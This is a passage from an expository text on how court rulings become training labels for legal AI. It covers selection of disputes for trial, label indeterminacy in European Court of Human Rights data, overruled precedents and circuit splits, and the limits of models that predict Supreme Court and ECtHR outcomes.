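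The answer key is easiest to defend for Wyoming. The rule there depends on where the accident happened, and the file gives the location. A judge who applied Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas misapplied the rule on any ordinary reading. Under South Dakota's standard, the judge weighs several connections, including where the injury happened and where the parties live. Courts often give most weight to a home state that both parties share, so the key selects that state's law, but the wording allows a judge to give more weight to the place of the accident. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the key under a standard may be using discretion that the law grants. In those cases, GPT-5's perfect score shows that it agreed with the professors' reading, but doesn't show that every other reading was wrong.

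The realists' critics could fairly object that the war-crimes appeal has no correct answer to measure judges against. "Following the law" meant following a weak precedent, and a judge who thought that precedent badly reasoned and declined to extend it might have been doing what a good appeals judge should.

For some legal standards, researchers compare models directly with people instead of using an answer key. Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel examined whether models track human judgments of what is "reasonable", a test that courts use in contract, accident and criminal cases, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). The models performed well in some areas but showed worrying tendencies in others, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). Katz and Zamir likewise designed their method for questions that cannot be shown to have a single correct answer. A model's consistency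 cannot replace an answer key on such questions, and it may not last. Research described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* found that models' readings of legal texts were inconsistent over time.

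## Which disputes get a final ruling, and how long does it hold?

Researchers chose the cases for the experiments on judges. In an ordinary dataset of court decisions, the people in the dispute determine whether their case appears, because a court rules only if somebody sues and the two sides don't settle first. A tenant whose landlord keeps her deposit may decide it isn't worth pursuing, or may get it back by sending an angry letter. If she does sue, the landlord may pay the day before the hearing. None of these disputes produces a ruling, and they may differ from the ones that reach a judge. Researchers call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

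### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presents the best-known theory of which disputes go to trial. In this theory, every negligence dispute lies on a line according to how careless the defendant was, and the legal standard is a point on that line. Defendants to the right of the standard were too careless and would lose at trial, while those to the left would win. The plaintiff and defendant both know where the standard is, but they can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors follow a bell curve.

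Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for $100,000. She thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, which gives her a 50% chance. The driver thinks it lies one standard deviation to the left, which gives her a 16% chance. A trial would cost each side $15,000 and a settlement $5,000. The cyclist won't accept less than $40,000, because she expects $50,000 from a trial but would spend an extra $10,000 to get it. The driver won't pay more than $26,000, so they go to trial.

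Now suppose the driver was looking at his phone, and both sides place the case far to the right of the standard. Their estimates are still one standard deviation apart, but this far from the standard, the cyclist puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and the driver puts it at 97.7%. She will accept anything above about $90,000 and he will pay up to about $108,000, so they settle.

In general, the two sides go to trial when

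*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

Here *p* and *d* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake. For the cyclist and the driver, the right-hand side is 0.2. Their estimates differ by 0.34 in the first case and by about 0.02 in the second.

Trials therefore cluster near the standard. As the parties estimate more accurately, the cluster tightens until about as many tried cases lie just on one side of the standard as on the other. Plaintiffs then win about half of all trials, whatever the law requires. If a legislature demanded more care from drivers, many cyclists would get better settlements, but trials would cluster around the new standard and cyclists would still win about half of them.

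This 50% prediction assumes that the parties settle whenever some price would suit them both, that their estimates are almost perfect, and that they have the same amount at stake. A surgeon who fears for her reputation has more to lose than the patient has to gain, so she will settle some cases that another defendant would fight. Patients will then win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

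In Priest and Klein's model, the law has no gaps. Everybody knows the rule, and every case falls on one side of it. Trials are difficult only because the parties are unsure which side their own case falls on, so a court full of close cases is not by itself evidence that the law is indeterminate.

### How the model has fared

Nearly every study that has checked whether plaintiffs win half of their trials has found that they don't (Klerman and Lee 2025, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*). This doesn't refute Priest and Klein's model, which predicts exactly half only when both sides have equal stakes, which they often don't, and only in the limit as the parties' errors and the share of cases tried approach zero. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many cases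 on motions before trial. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20% or lower.

Tests that allow for this have supported the model more. Joel Waldfogel found in 1995 that plaintiffs won close to half of their trials in types of case where trials were rare, and that their win rate varied widely where trials were common. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) estimated the stakes and the parties' uncertainty separately and found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Chang and Hubbard found strongly suggestive evidence for the model in about half a million observations from Taiwan.

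Later theorists assumed that one side has better information than the other, and in most of their models the 50% prediction no longer holds. Suppose a hospital knows whether its surgeon made a mistake, but the patient doesn't. The patient offers to settle for a fixed sum. The hospital accepts if the surgeon was at fault and goes to trial if not, so patients lose most of the trials even if most of their complaints were justified.

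The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, holds in nearly all of these models and has much better evidence. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, in which experts reviewed the files of malpractice claims, including settled ones. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of trials would. An AI model trained on the verdicts would underestimate how often doctors are at fault.

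In thirteenth-century England, victims could prosecute crimes privately and often settled. For a time, judges ignored these settlements and took the jury's verdict anyway, so Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, could compare verdicts in settled and litigated cases. Klerman and Lee give the share of guilty defendants as 82% in litigated cases and 37% in settled ones, but they also say accusers had a low success rate at trial, so they may have reversed the two figures.

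There is also some evidence against selection effects. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) used the statements that New York lawyers file when a case closes, and found that settlements and court awards were very similar after accounting for plaintiffs who won nothing. Selection effects in these cases may have been small or absent, but the standard models of selection can produce the same pattern.

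Win rates seem to be some evidence about the law, although Priest and Klein thought selection was strong enough to make them useless. Siegelman and John Donohue expected employment discrimination claims to be weaker in recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs did win less often then. So outcome labels carry some information about the merits of claims, though a developer can't infer the merits directly from the percentages.

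### What selection does to a dataset

Imagine 1,000 disputes, of which 900 are clear and 100 are close. The parties take 2% of the clear ones and 30% of the close ones to trial, so the court decides 18 clear cases and 30 close ones. More than 60% of its cases are close, although only 10% of the disputes were. Suppose two judges would agree about every clear dispute and disagree about half of the close ones. They would disagree about 31% of the decided cases but only 5% of all the disputes. Anyone who measured the stability of law from judgments alone would seriously underestimate it, much as Solum thought critical scholars did by teaching from casebooks.

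With the same numbers, nine-tenths of the disputes are clear, but they supply only 18 labels for training. The shortage is worse for conduct that nobody disputes. Thousands of shops give refunds on time every day, and no court rules that they obeyed the law. An AI system that handles refunds will mostly encounter situations like these, but the court records it learned from describe shops that ended up in a dispute. Judges decide some clear cases, but there is no reason to expect these to cover the law evenly.

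The appeals process filters disputes further. Beim and Rader (2024) found in *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* that the US Supreme Court is more likely to settle a disagreement between appeals courts if the question divides people ideologically. The Court's decisions, which are among the easiest to collect, therefore make law look more political and more uncertain than it is overall.

### Disputes with no outcome

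A developer could try to correct the sample by adding settled cases, but would then have no outcome to record for them. This is label indeterminacy, which arises when an intervention such as a settlement stops anyone from observing the outcome. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) takes the idea from research on medicine. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Leaving the jailed defendants out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because judges didn't pick them at random.

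Label indeterminacy is different from legal indeterminacy. If a landlord plainly misses a thirty-day deadline for returning a deposit and settles with the tenant before the hearing, the law has one answer but there is no outcome label. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, the case about the mother who saw her injured family in hospital, the outcome label is easy to find because the House of Lords ruled, even if the earlier law left the question open. Settlement affects correctness labels much less than outcome labels, because a lawyer can read the statute and mark the landlord's conduct "violation" without knowing what the judge would have done.

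### Nine ways to label the same cases

Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of missing labels matters, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most of the court's important cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose rulings are final, either because a party asks for a referral after the Chamber's ruling or because the Chamber hands the case over without ruling on it. They took the Grand Chamber's decisions as ground truth and treated Chamber rulings as indeterminate, since the Grand Chamber might have decided those cases differently.

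Steging and Zbiegień's dataset had 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases from 1968 to 2023, all about the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model predicted from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. They trained it on cases from before 2015 and tested it on later ones, 871 from Chambers and 34 from the Grand Chamber. Because the court had found a violation in 87% of the earlier Chamber cases, they built seven training sets with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. For each set, they tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, for a total of 63 training runs.

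Reweighting, one of the nine methods, drops the Chamber cases and gives extra weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them. If only one case in twenty of a certain kind reaches the Grand Chamber, that case counts twenty times. Reweighting fails if some kinds of case never reach the Grand Chamber, or if the reasons for a referral don't appear in the data. Five other methods use the votes of the seven Chamber judges. One of these gives the case a soft label, so a 4–3 vote for a violation becomes 4/7.

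The table gives the average score for each method, with the standard deviation across the seven training sets after the ± sign.

| Treatment of Chamber cases | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the Chamber's ruling | −4.7 ± 6.1 | 14.4 ± 2.6 |
| Drop them | 18.7 ± 20.0 | 0.1 ± 3.0 |
| Drop them and reweight | 23.1 ± 17.4 | 1.2 ± 6.8 |
| Copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 ± 11.0 | 9.1 ± 6.6 |
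| Treat each judge's vote as a separate label | −5.9 ± 14.7 | 16.2 ± 4.4 |
| Use the share of votes as a soft label | 1.9 ± 17.3 | 14.5 ± 3.9 |
| "Violation" if any judge found one | 1.4 ± 19.2 | 11.6 ± 5.5 |
| "No violation" if any judge found none | 3.9 ± 16.6 | 14.4 ± 3.1 |
| Keep only unanimous rulings | 1.3 ± 13.4 | 15.2 ± 3.7 |

The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100. A perfect model scores 100 and one that guesses scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a model that always answered "violation" would get about 70% of the Chamber test cases right, though it would score 0 on this measure.

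Research on predicting judgments usually accepts the Chamber's ruling, but this approach did slightly worse than guessing on Grand Chamber cases. The two methods that ignored Chamber cases did best on Grand Chamber cases and learned almost nothing about Chambers. The two bodies might decide differently or receive different cases, or the result might be luck. With 34 test cases, a model that guessed at random would typically score about 17 points above or below zero, and the best average in the Grand Chamber column is 23.

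The method also changed the answers in individual cases. Steging and Zbiegień show one case for which the average prediction, where 1 means a violation, was 0.02 after training on unanimous rulings and 0.93 when a single judge's vote for a violation was enough. A second case had an equally wide gap between training on unanimous rulings and reweighting. Both were ordinary Chamber cases that had divided the judges, and Steging and Zbiegień found nothing in them to explain the difference.

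These two examples were picked to illustrate the problem, and the models behind them were weak. The models could read only about 4,100 tokens (words or parts of words), so Steging and Zbiegień had to cut the middle out of more than half of the Grand Chamber training cases. The sets without Chamber cases contained 116 examples each. A stronger model might give steadier predictions, but it still couldn't establish how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on a case that the Grand Chamber never heard. Steging and Zbiegień don't recommend any of the nine methods, because each relies on an assumption that nobody can check.

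Calling the Chamber rulings indeterminate was also a choice. They are binding unless the Grand Chamber changes them, and a developer who wanted to predict Chamber rulings would have a known label for each one. A settled case is harder to label because no court has ruled on it. Six of the nine methods need a Chamber's ruling or its judges' votes, so for a settled dispute a developer would have to pay lawyers for opinions instead.

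### Overruled precedents

Even a final ruling from the highest court may not last. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026) reports that 236 of the US Supreme Court's 29,202 rulings up to the 2024 term overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, so the Court has overturned 292 decisions in total, or about 1% of all its decisions. The overturned decisions had stood for an average of 29 years. Seventy-one lasted a decade or less, and ten lasted at least a century.

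The risk that a ruling will be overturned varies by subject. Criminal procedure makes up 11% of the Court's cases but 27% of those that overturned a precedent. Federal tax makes up 5% of its cases and under 3% of those that overturned a precedent, so a label about tax is probably safer than one about police searches.

These counts miss some overrulings. Pew relied on a list that includes a precedent only if a later majority said it was overruling that precedent or used equivalent language. The GPO's official list, *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), warns that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases and may disagree about it. The legal scholar Adam Feldman described such unannounced overrulings in an interview with Rascoe (2026), *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent*. A program that searched opinions for the word "overruled"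 would miss them. One overruling can also undo many labels, because lower courts may have followed the old precedent in hundreds of cases.

A recent example concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop the president from dismissing the agency's commissioners without a good reason. The Court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes. After 91 years, the right answer to whether the president may dismiss an FTC commissioner over a policy disagreement changed from no to yes.

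The justices had signaled that they might overrule the precedent. They had narrowed it from 2010 onwards and written that part of its reasoning had "not withstood the test of time". Yet when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had no likelihood of success, because the precedent was directly on point and still in force. A lawyer who shared Holmes's view of law as prediction might by then have told the president that he would eventually win, but a lower-court judge still had to rule against him. Most overrulings are harder to predict, partly because the Court has never given a full list of the factors it considers, as the Congressional Research Service notes in an earlier survey of overruled decisions.

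On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Dozens of other agencies have protections like the FTC's, and the Court left those for later cases. So the label for the FTC changed, the label for the Federal Reserve stayed the same, and many others that had looked secure became doubtful. Somebody maintaining a dataset would have to read the opinions to find out which labels were affected and how.

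### Wrong labels and expired labels

Legislatures also change the law, so a label that was correct when the court ruled can later expire. Suppose a state gave landlords sixty days to return a deposit until 2020, when the legislature cut the limit to thirty. In 2018 one landlord took forty-five days, and a court correctly found no violation. In 2022 another landlord took forty-five days, and a judge using an old copy of the statute also found no violation. The two entries look identical in the dataset, but only the 2022 label was wrong when the court ruled.

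A developer should correct the wrong label but keep the expired one, with dates attached. If the amendment covers only later tenancies, a court hearing a dispute in 2021 about a tenancy that ended in 2019 must still apply the sixty-day limit. The label therefore needs the date of the conduct as well as the date of the judgment. Without those dates, the labels for forty-five days would conflict, and a model trained on both periods might treat a clear rule as uncertain.

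It is less clear whether an overruled precedent was always wrong or was correct until it was overruled. The majority in *Slaughter* argued from the Constitution's text and early history, which implies that the Court made a mistake in 1935, so the old label was never right. Dworkin's theory allows for that. On Hart's theory, the precedent was law until the Court overruled it, even if the 1935 judges misread the Constitution. Developers don't have to resolve this if they specify what the label records. For example, the question of what a lower court had to hold in 2025 has a definite answer on either theory.

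### Answers that depend on the place

Federal appeals courts sometimes disagree on the same legal question, which is called a circuit split, so some labels must record where an answer holds as well as when. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly 100 splits arose or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved in July 2026. The Supreme Court can't keep up with the appeals courts, which issue around 3,400 precedential opinions a year.

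When appeals courts split on a question, each side's label remains correct for the trial courts in its own region. In a region where the appeals court hasn't ruled, trial judges may follow either side, and no label is binding yet. If the Supreme Court then settles the question, the losing side's labels all become outdated at once, and the undecided regions get a binding answer for the first time.

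A new split between appeals courts can also make a label less likely to last without changing it. Suppose five appeals courts have read a statute the same way and a sixth then reads it differently. Trial courts in the first five regions must still follow their own appeals court's reading, but the Supreme Court now has a reason to take up the question. Developers can watch for new splits, for example in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026), which covers splits that emerged or widened in decisions from July 2026. Because the Supreme Court favours ideologically divisive questions, a split over a technical point of bankruptcy procedure may well outlast one over immigration.

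## What do models learn from court outcomes?

Once a developer has chosen which rulings to keep and how to label them, the usual next step is to train a model to predict them. Researchers were trying this decades before language models existed. They normally report accuracy, the share of cases a model predicts correctly. A model can predict cases correctly for reasons that have little to do with law, so high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the law settles those cases.

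### Three early tests

In 2004, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn published the best-known comparison of a statistical model and legal experts at predicting Supreme Court decisions, covering the term that began in October 2002. According to Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026), the model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner (the side asking for review) made a constitutional claim. It did not use briefs or precedents. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields. The model predicted 75% of the cases correctly, compared with 59% for the experts, or 66% when the experts' predictions on each case were combined by vote.

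Someone who knew no law could normally do about as well as the experts' vote, which was 66% accurate, by always picking the petitioner. The Supreme Court tends to take cases it wants to reverse, and petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman (2026).

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments to predict whether the court had found a violation, and were right 79% of the time. Their data had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have scored 50%. A year later Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a model on two centuries of Supreme Court cases, training it only on cases earlier than those it predicted. It correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of 240,000 votes, as Digital Trends reported. Over the most recent century, it was nearly five percentage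 points more accurate than a simple rule based on the usual result.

### Is prediction now superhuman?

Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, makes the strongest recent claim that a model can predict Supreme Court decisions better than people. He further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on lower-court decisions, briefs and transcripts of oral argument from the Court's 2010 to 2023 terms. He then compared its predictions for the 2024 term with those of older models and the players of FantasySCOTUS, a website where people predict the Court's decisions.

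| Predictor, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 76% | 81% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model | 75% | 68% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 72% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 46 of the 56 test cases, while always predicting reversal would have got 41 right. The model identified seven of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court, and wrongly predicted that result in two others. Its lead over the players was about three cases, and with so few cases the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The players had some advantages, since they could read commentary and change their predictions until just before the decision, while the model had to stop when oral argument ended. But the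 players were clearly better at predicting votes. A forecaster can do worse on votes and still do better on cases because a wrongly predicted vote affects the predicted outcome only if it changes the majority.

Other tests of language models are less favourable. Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues asked several general-purpose models to predict the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, and even the best did slightly worse than that year's players. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. An informal test described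 in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* found the same tendency. A model given the briefs for the 2024 term predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous, but 42% were.

Results from other courts and tribunals are mixed. The literature review in *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models without special training did worse on European Court and Swiss cases than models trained for the task. Steffek's *AI Based Court Outcome Prediction* reports that in British employment tribunal cases, human experts were better at predicting clear wins and losses, while AI was better at predicting partial wins and other mixed outcomes. Earlier, the company CaseCrunch announced that it had beaten lawyers by 86% to 62.3% in a contest reported by the Law Gazette. The contest used 775 complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance,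 each with a yes-or-no answer from the financial ombudsman, so it tested one narrow and repetitive kind of dispute.

Models can beat lawyers in some contests, but evidence up to the 2024 term suggests that they predict Supreme Court decisions only about as well as a well-informed crowd. Blackman, who founded FantasySCOTUS, recalled on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that its best players used to get as many as 85% of cases right. All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may well beat the crowd. But Blackman thinks the Court has become more predictable because new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. Accuracy could therefore rise even without better models.

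### How the answer gets into the test

In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting court judgments and concluded that only about 7% of them actually did so. Many of the rest gave the model information that nobody would have had before the ruling.

Researchers studying the European Court usually take the facts of each case from the judgment, which the Court writes after it has decided. Suppose a prisoner complains about his cell. Judges who are going to find a violation have a reason to record that the cell had no window and the toilet had no door, while judges who are going to reject the complaint may mention only that he shared the cell with two others. A model trained on such descriptions can learn how judges write once they have decided. This objection applies to the 79% accuracy that Aletras and colleagues reported. A lawyer advising the prisoner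 before the hearing has only his account and the prison's records, and the model might do much worse with those.

A poor model can also look good when most of the test cases have the same outcome. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 22 European Court cases on freedom of expression. With two of the three prompts, the model got 77% right, and with the third it got one more case right. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%.

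Many researchers choose their test cases at random, so a model may train on a ruling from May and then "predict" one from March. The European Court may also decide twenty nearly identical complaints about the same slow national court, and a random split will put some in the training set and some in the test set. Stiglitz notes that Supreme Court cases from the same term also share influences, such as relations among the justices or a conflict with the president. Testing only on later cases keeps this shared information out of the training set, but makes prediction harder. Steging and Zbiegień cite earlier research that tested European Court predictions this way and got average scores between 8 and 26, depending on the year, on the scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100.

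Decision dates can reveal outcomes to a model even when researchers train it on earlier cases and test it on later ones. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model used information about when the Court announced each decision, and a divided court often takes longer to decide. When Stiglitz limited the model to what an observer knows at oral argument, its score for the 2024 term fell from 75% to 73%, the same as always predicting reversal.

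Another problem with language models is that they may have been trained on text about the cases they are tested on. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised European Court cases, especially famous ones. They switched to judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it could have included about half of those too. Stillwell and Harrington largely avoided this problem by using models released before the 2025 term began. Llama 3.1 also came out before the term Stiglitz tested it on, but he used newer language models to extract information from the briefs. If the training data for any of those models included a case's outcome, the summary could have contained a hint of it.

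### Split votes at the European Court

A test without any of these flaws would still treat a 4–3 ruling and a 7–0 ruling as equally certain. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes for about 11,000 European Court cases. Applicants often say that a state has broken several articles of the European Convention, and the judges vote on each, so the dataset consists of 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. Only about 7% of the pairs had a split vote. In about 60% of the Chamber splits, a single judge disagreed with the other six. (While assembling the data, Xu and colleagues also found that about 2% of the training cases had inconsistent information about which articles the state had violated, so even outcome labels need checking.)

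They trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, on cases up to 2016 and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted violations that were real with the share of real violations that the model identified, was 69 out of 100 when the judges were unanimous and 54 when they were split. This suggests that some of the cases that divided the judges were also harder for the model to predict. Among the split cases, though, how hard a case was for the model to predict was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges divided.

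The model's confidence matched the judges' votes poorly. If four of seven judges (57%) find a violation and the model gives a violation a 95% probability, the gap is 38 percentage points. The average gap was 41 points for split votes and 25 for unanimous ones. Training the model on the share of votes instead of the result alone reduced the gap for split votes by less than one point. A standard correction reduced it to 28 points, but mainly by lowering the model's confidence in all its answers, which raised the gap for unanimous votes to 37.

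LegalBERT is weak by current standards, and a better model might do better here. Stiglitz's model gave fairly reliable probabilities. When it put the chance of a reversal vote at about 70%, the justice voted to reverse about 70% of the time. But a model can give reliable probabilities without matching how the judges divide. A forecaster may say 70% because the judges are divided or because the forecaster hasn't read the file. Only the first reason concerns the law or the judges, and the number alone doesn't show which reason applies.

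Xu and colleagues also found that votes were more divided when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group and when the state being sued ranked high for democracy. Votes were slightly less divided in the "key cases" that the Court picks out each year, which often raise new legal questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that social and political context contributed more to the division among judges than unclear law did. The evidence is rather weak, because the Court chooses its key cases after deciding them and may prefer those on which its judges agreed.

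### Good reasons and correct predictions

If a model predicts outcomes by working out the law, better legal reasoning should lead to better predictions. Raina and colleagues tested this on their freedom of expression cases. The European Court analyses such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 three different prompts. The first offered no guidance, the second set out the four steps as a legal expert would apply them, and the third had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's analysis with the Court's and rated how thoroughly it covered each step, from 1 to 5.

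The expert's instructions raised the average rating of the reasoning from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not make the predictions more accurate. Across 60 rated answers, the correlation between the reasoning's rating and whether the prediction was correct was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers with correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those with incorrect predictions.

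One case was about printouts and photocopies posted to a prisoner in Turkey. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check piles of loose paper for hidden messages, which made the printouts and photocopies different from published books. The model went through the steps but missed this practical point.

The study is too small to show that reasoning and prediction are unrelated. The 60 answers came from only 22 cases, the model was wrong about four or five of them under each prompt, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. Even if the 60 answers had been independent, the results would be compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. The finding does show that a fairly thorough legal analysis can lead to the wrong result about as easily as to the right one. We would also expect this finding if the model mostly relied on the fact that applicants usually win.

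### How disagreement limits accuracy

As Fischman's figures for the New York asylum judges showed, disagreement between judges limits any model that doesn't know who the judge is. The limit is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose that a share *p* of a court's judges would find a violation in a particular case, and the court picks one of them at random. The best prediction is whatever most of the judges would do, and the chance that it is right is

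maximum accuracy = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Two judges picked at random would disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the limit on accuracy falls as disagreement rises.

| Share of judges who would find a violation | Chance that two judges disagree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 80% | 32% | 80% |
| 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The limit on accuracy for a whole dataset is the average of the limits for its cases, and the overall disagreement rate alone doesn't determine it. Suppose two randomly chosen judges on a court would disagree about 32% of cases. If the judges split 80 to 20 on every case, the best possible accuracy is 80%. If they are unanimous in 36% of cases and evenly divided in the other 64%, the disagreement rate is still 32%, but the best possible accuracy is only 68%. In the second court, the labels are completely reliable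 for the unanimous cases but no better than a coin toss for the rest.

Voting in panels raises the limit. If six-sevenths of a court's judges would find a violation, and seven of them sit together and vote independently, a majority will find one about 99% of the time. A lone dissent in a Chamber of the European Court therefore doesn't make the result much harder to predict. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, 93% of the votes were unanimous, so LegalBERT's score of about 70 was probably far below the limit. Judges' reluctance to dissent may hide some disagreement, but it would have to hide a great deal to explain that score. A weak model and missing information are more likely causes.

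A model can gain accuracy by learning about the judge rather than the law. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model did, even though the general model was trained on far more examples.

### Accuracy from politics and procedure

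Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo built a model that predicted a Supreme Court justice's vote using only the other eight justices' votes in the same case and all nine justices' previous votes. It got 83% of votes right, as *DRAssist* (2025) reports. Stiglitz's model, which used the briefs, got a smaller share right. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's model wasn't forecasting, since nobody knows the other eight votes in advance, but its accuracy shows how often an observer can work out a justice's vote without knowing what the case is about.

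Oral argument gives a similar clue before the decision. In 28 cases studied by Chief Justice Roberts, the side that got more questions from the justices lost 86% of the time. Stiglitz's model used the transcripts to measure how often each justice questioned each side and how hostile the questions were. It predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly with the transcripts and 40 without them, one fewer than always predicting reversal. The briefs and the lower court's opinion contain most of the legal argument, but on their own they helped the model only a little with individual votes and not at all with picking winners. The improvement came largely from the justices' behavior, though not necessarily from their politics, since questions can reveal a justice's legal doubts as well as her sympathies.

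The model's mistakes also suggest that it had learned the justices' political habits. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man appealed his conviction for making false statements to a federal banking agency. The Court reversed because the statute forbids false statements and doesn't mention misleading ones. Stiglitz's model had expected Justices Alito and Thomas to uphold the conviction, probably because they usually side with prosecutors, but they voted with the majority. Stiglitz thinks their commitment to the wording of statutes may have outweighed their usual leaning. If so, the model wrongly predicted two votes that the text of the law decided.

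### Can a prediction show that the law is settled?

*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) notes that some researchers have proposed using prediction to identify correct legal outcomes. Stiglitz more cautiously suggests that an area where a model predicts well may be one where the law gives real guidance, because people can plan their lives around the law only if they can foresee how courts will apply it. His model got 11 of 12 cases about judicial power right but only 6 of 10 about criminal procedure, which he says might be an example of Hart's open texture. These samples are very small, and he admits that the model may just be worse at criminal cases, or that defendants facing prison may bring weaker and stranger arguments than companies do.

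Stiglitz adds that the Supreme Court hears some of the hardest cases in the country, so if a model can predict 82% of them, the rest of the law must be even more predictable. That may be true, but the 82% is poor evidence for it, because someone who always predicted a reversal would be right 73% of the time.

The larger difficulty is that judges can be most predictable when they disagree about the law. Stiglitz's model predicted 86% of votes correctly in 6–3 decisions, many of which followed the usual ideological lines, but only 75% in unanimous ones. Predictability is therefore a poor measure of how settled the law is, because by that measure the law would be clearer in cases that split the justices than in cases where all nine agreed. A company deciding whether to risk a lawsuit can still use the forecast, since it only needs to know who will win. But the forecast is a poor label for whether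 a decision is legally correct, and even as a label for the outcome it may become inaccurate when one of the six justices in the majority retires.

A model's failure to predict a case doesn't prove that the law is unsettled. LegalBERT did badly on many questions that seven judges answered unanimously, and the lawyers who argued those cases might have found some of them easy.

High accuracy would be better evidence of settled law if the model were given only facts recorded before the ruling, without the judges' identities, and if its predictions were equally accurate for judges of different political views. Even then, the model might have learned only that one type of party usually wins. A developer could test for this by changing the law in the question. For example, if a landlord took forty-five days to return a deposit, the developer could change the legal deadline from thirty days to sixty.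 A model that uses the statute should then change its answer, while one that has learned only that tenants usually win will not.

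## Can a legal answer be checked without a court?

Court outcomes exist only for disputes that reached judgment, and they reflect judges' habits as well as the law. Developers could instead check a legal answer with a program that encodes the rule, a checklist, or a language model that reads the legal text.

### Turning a rule into a program

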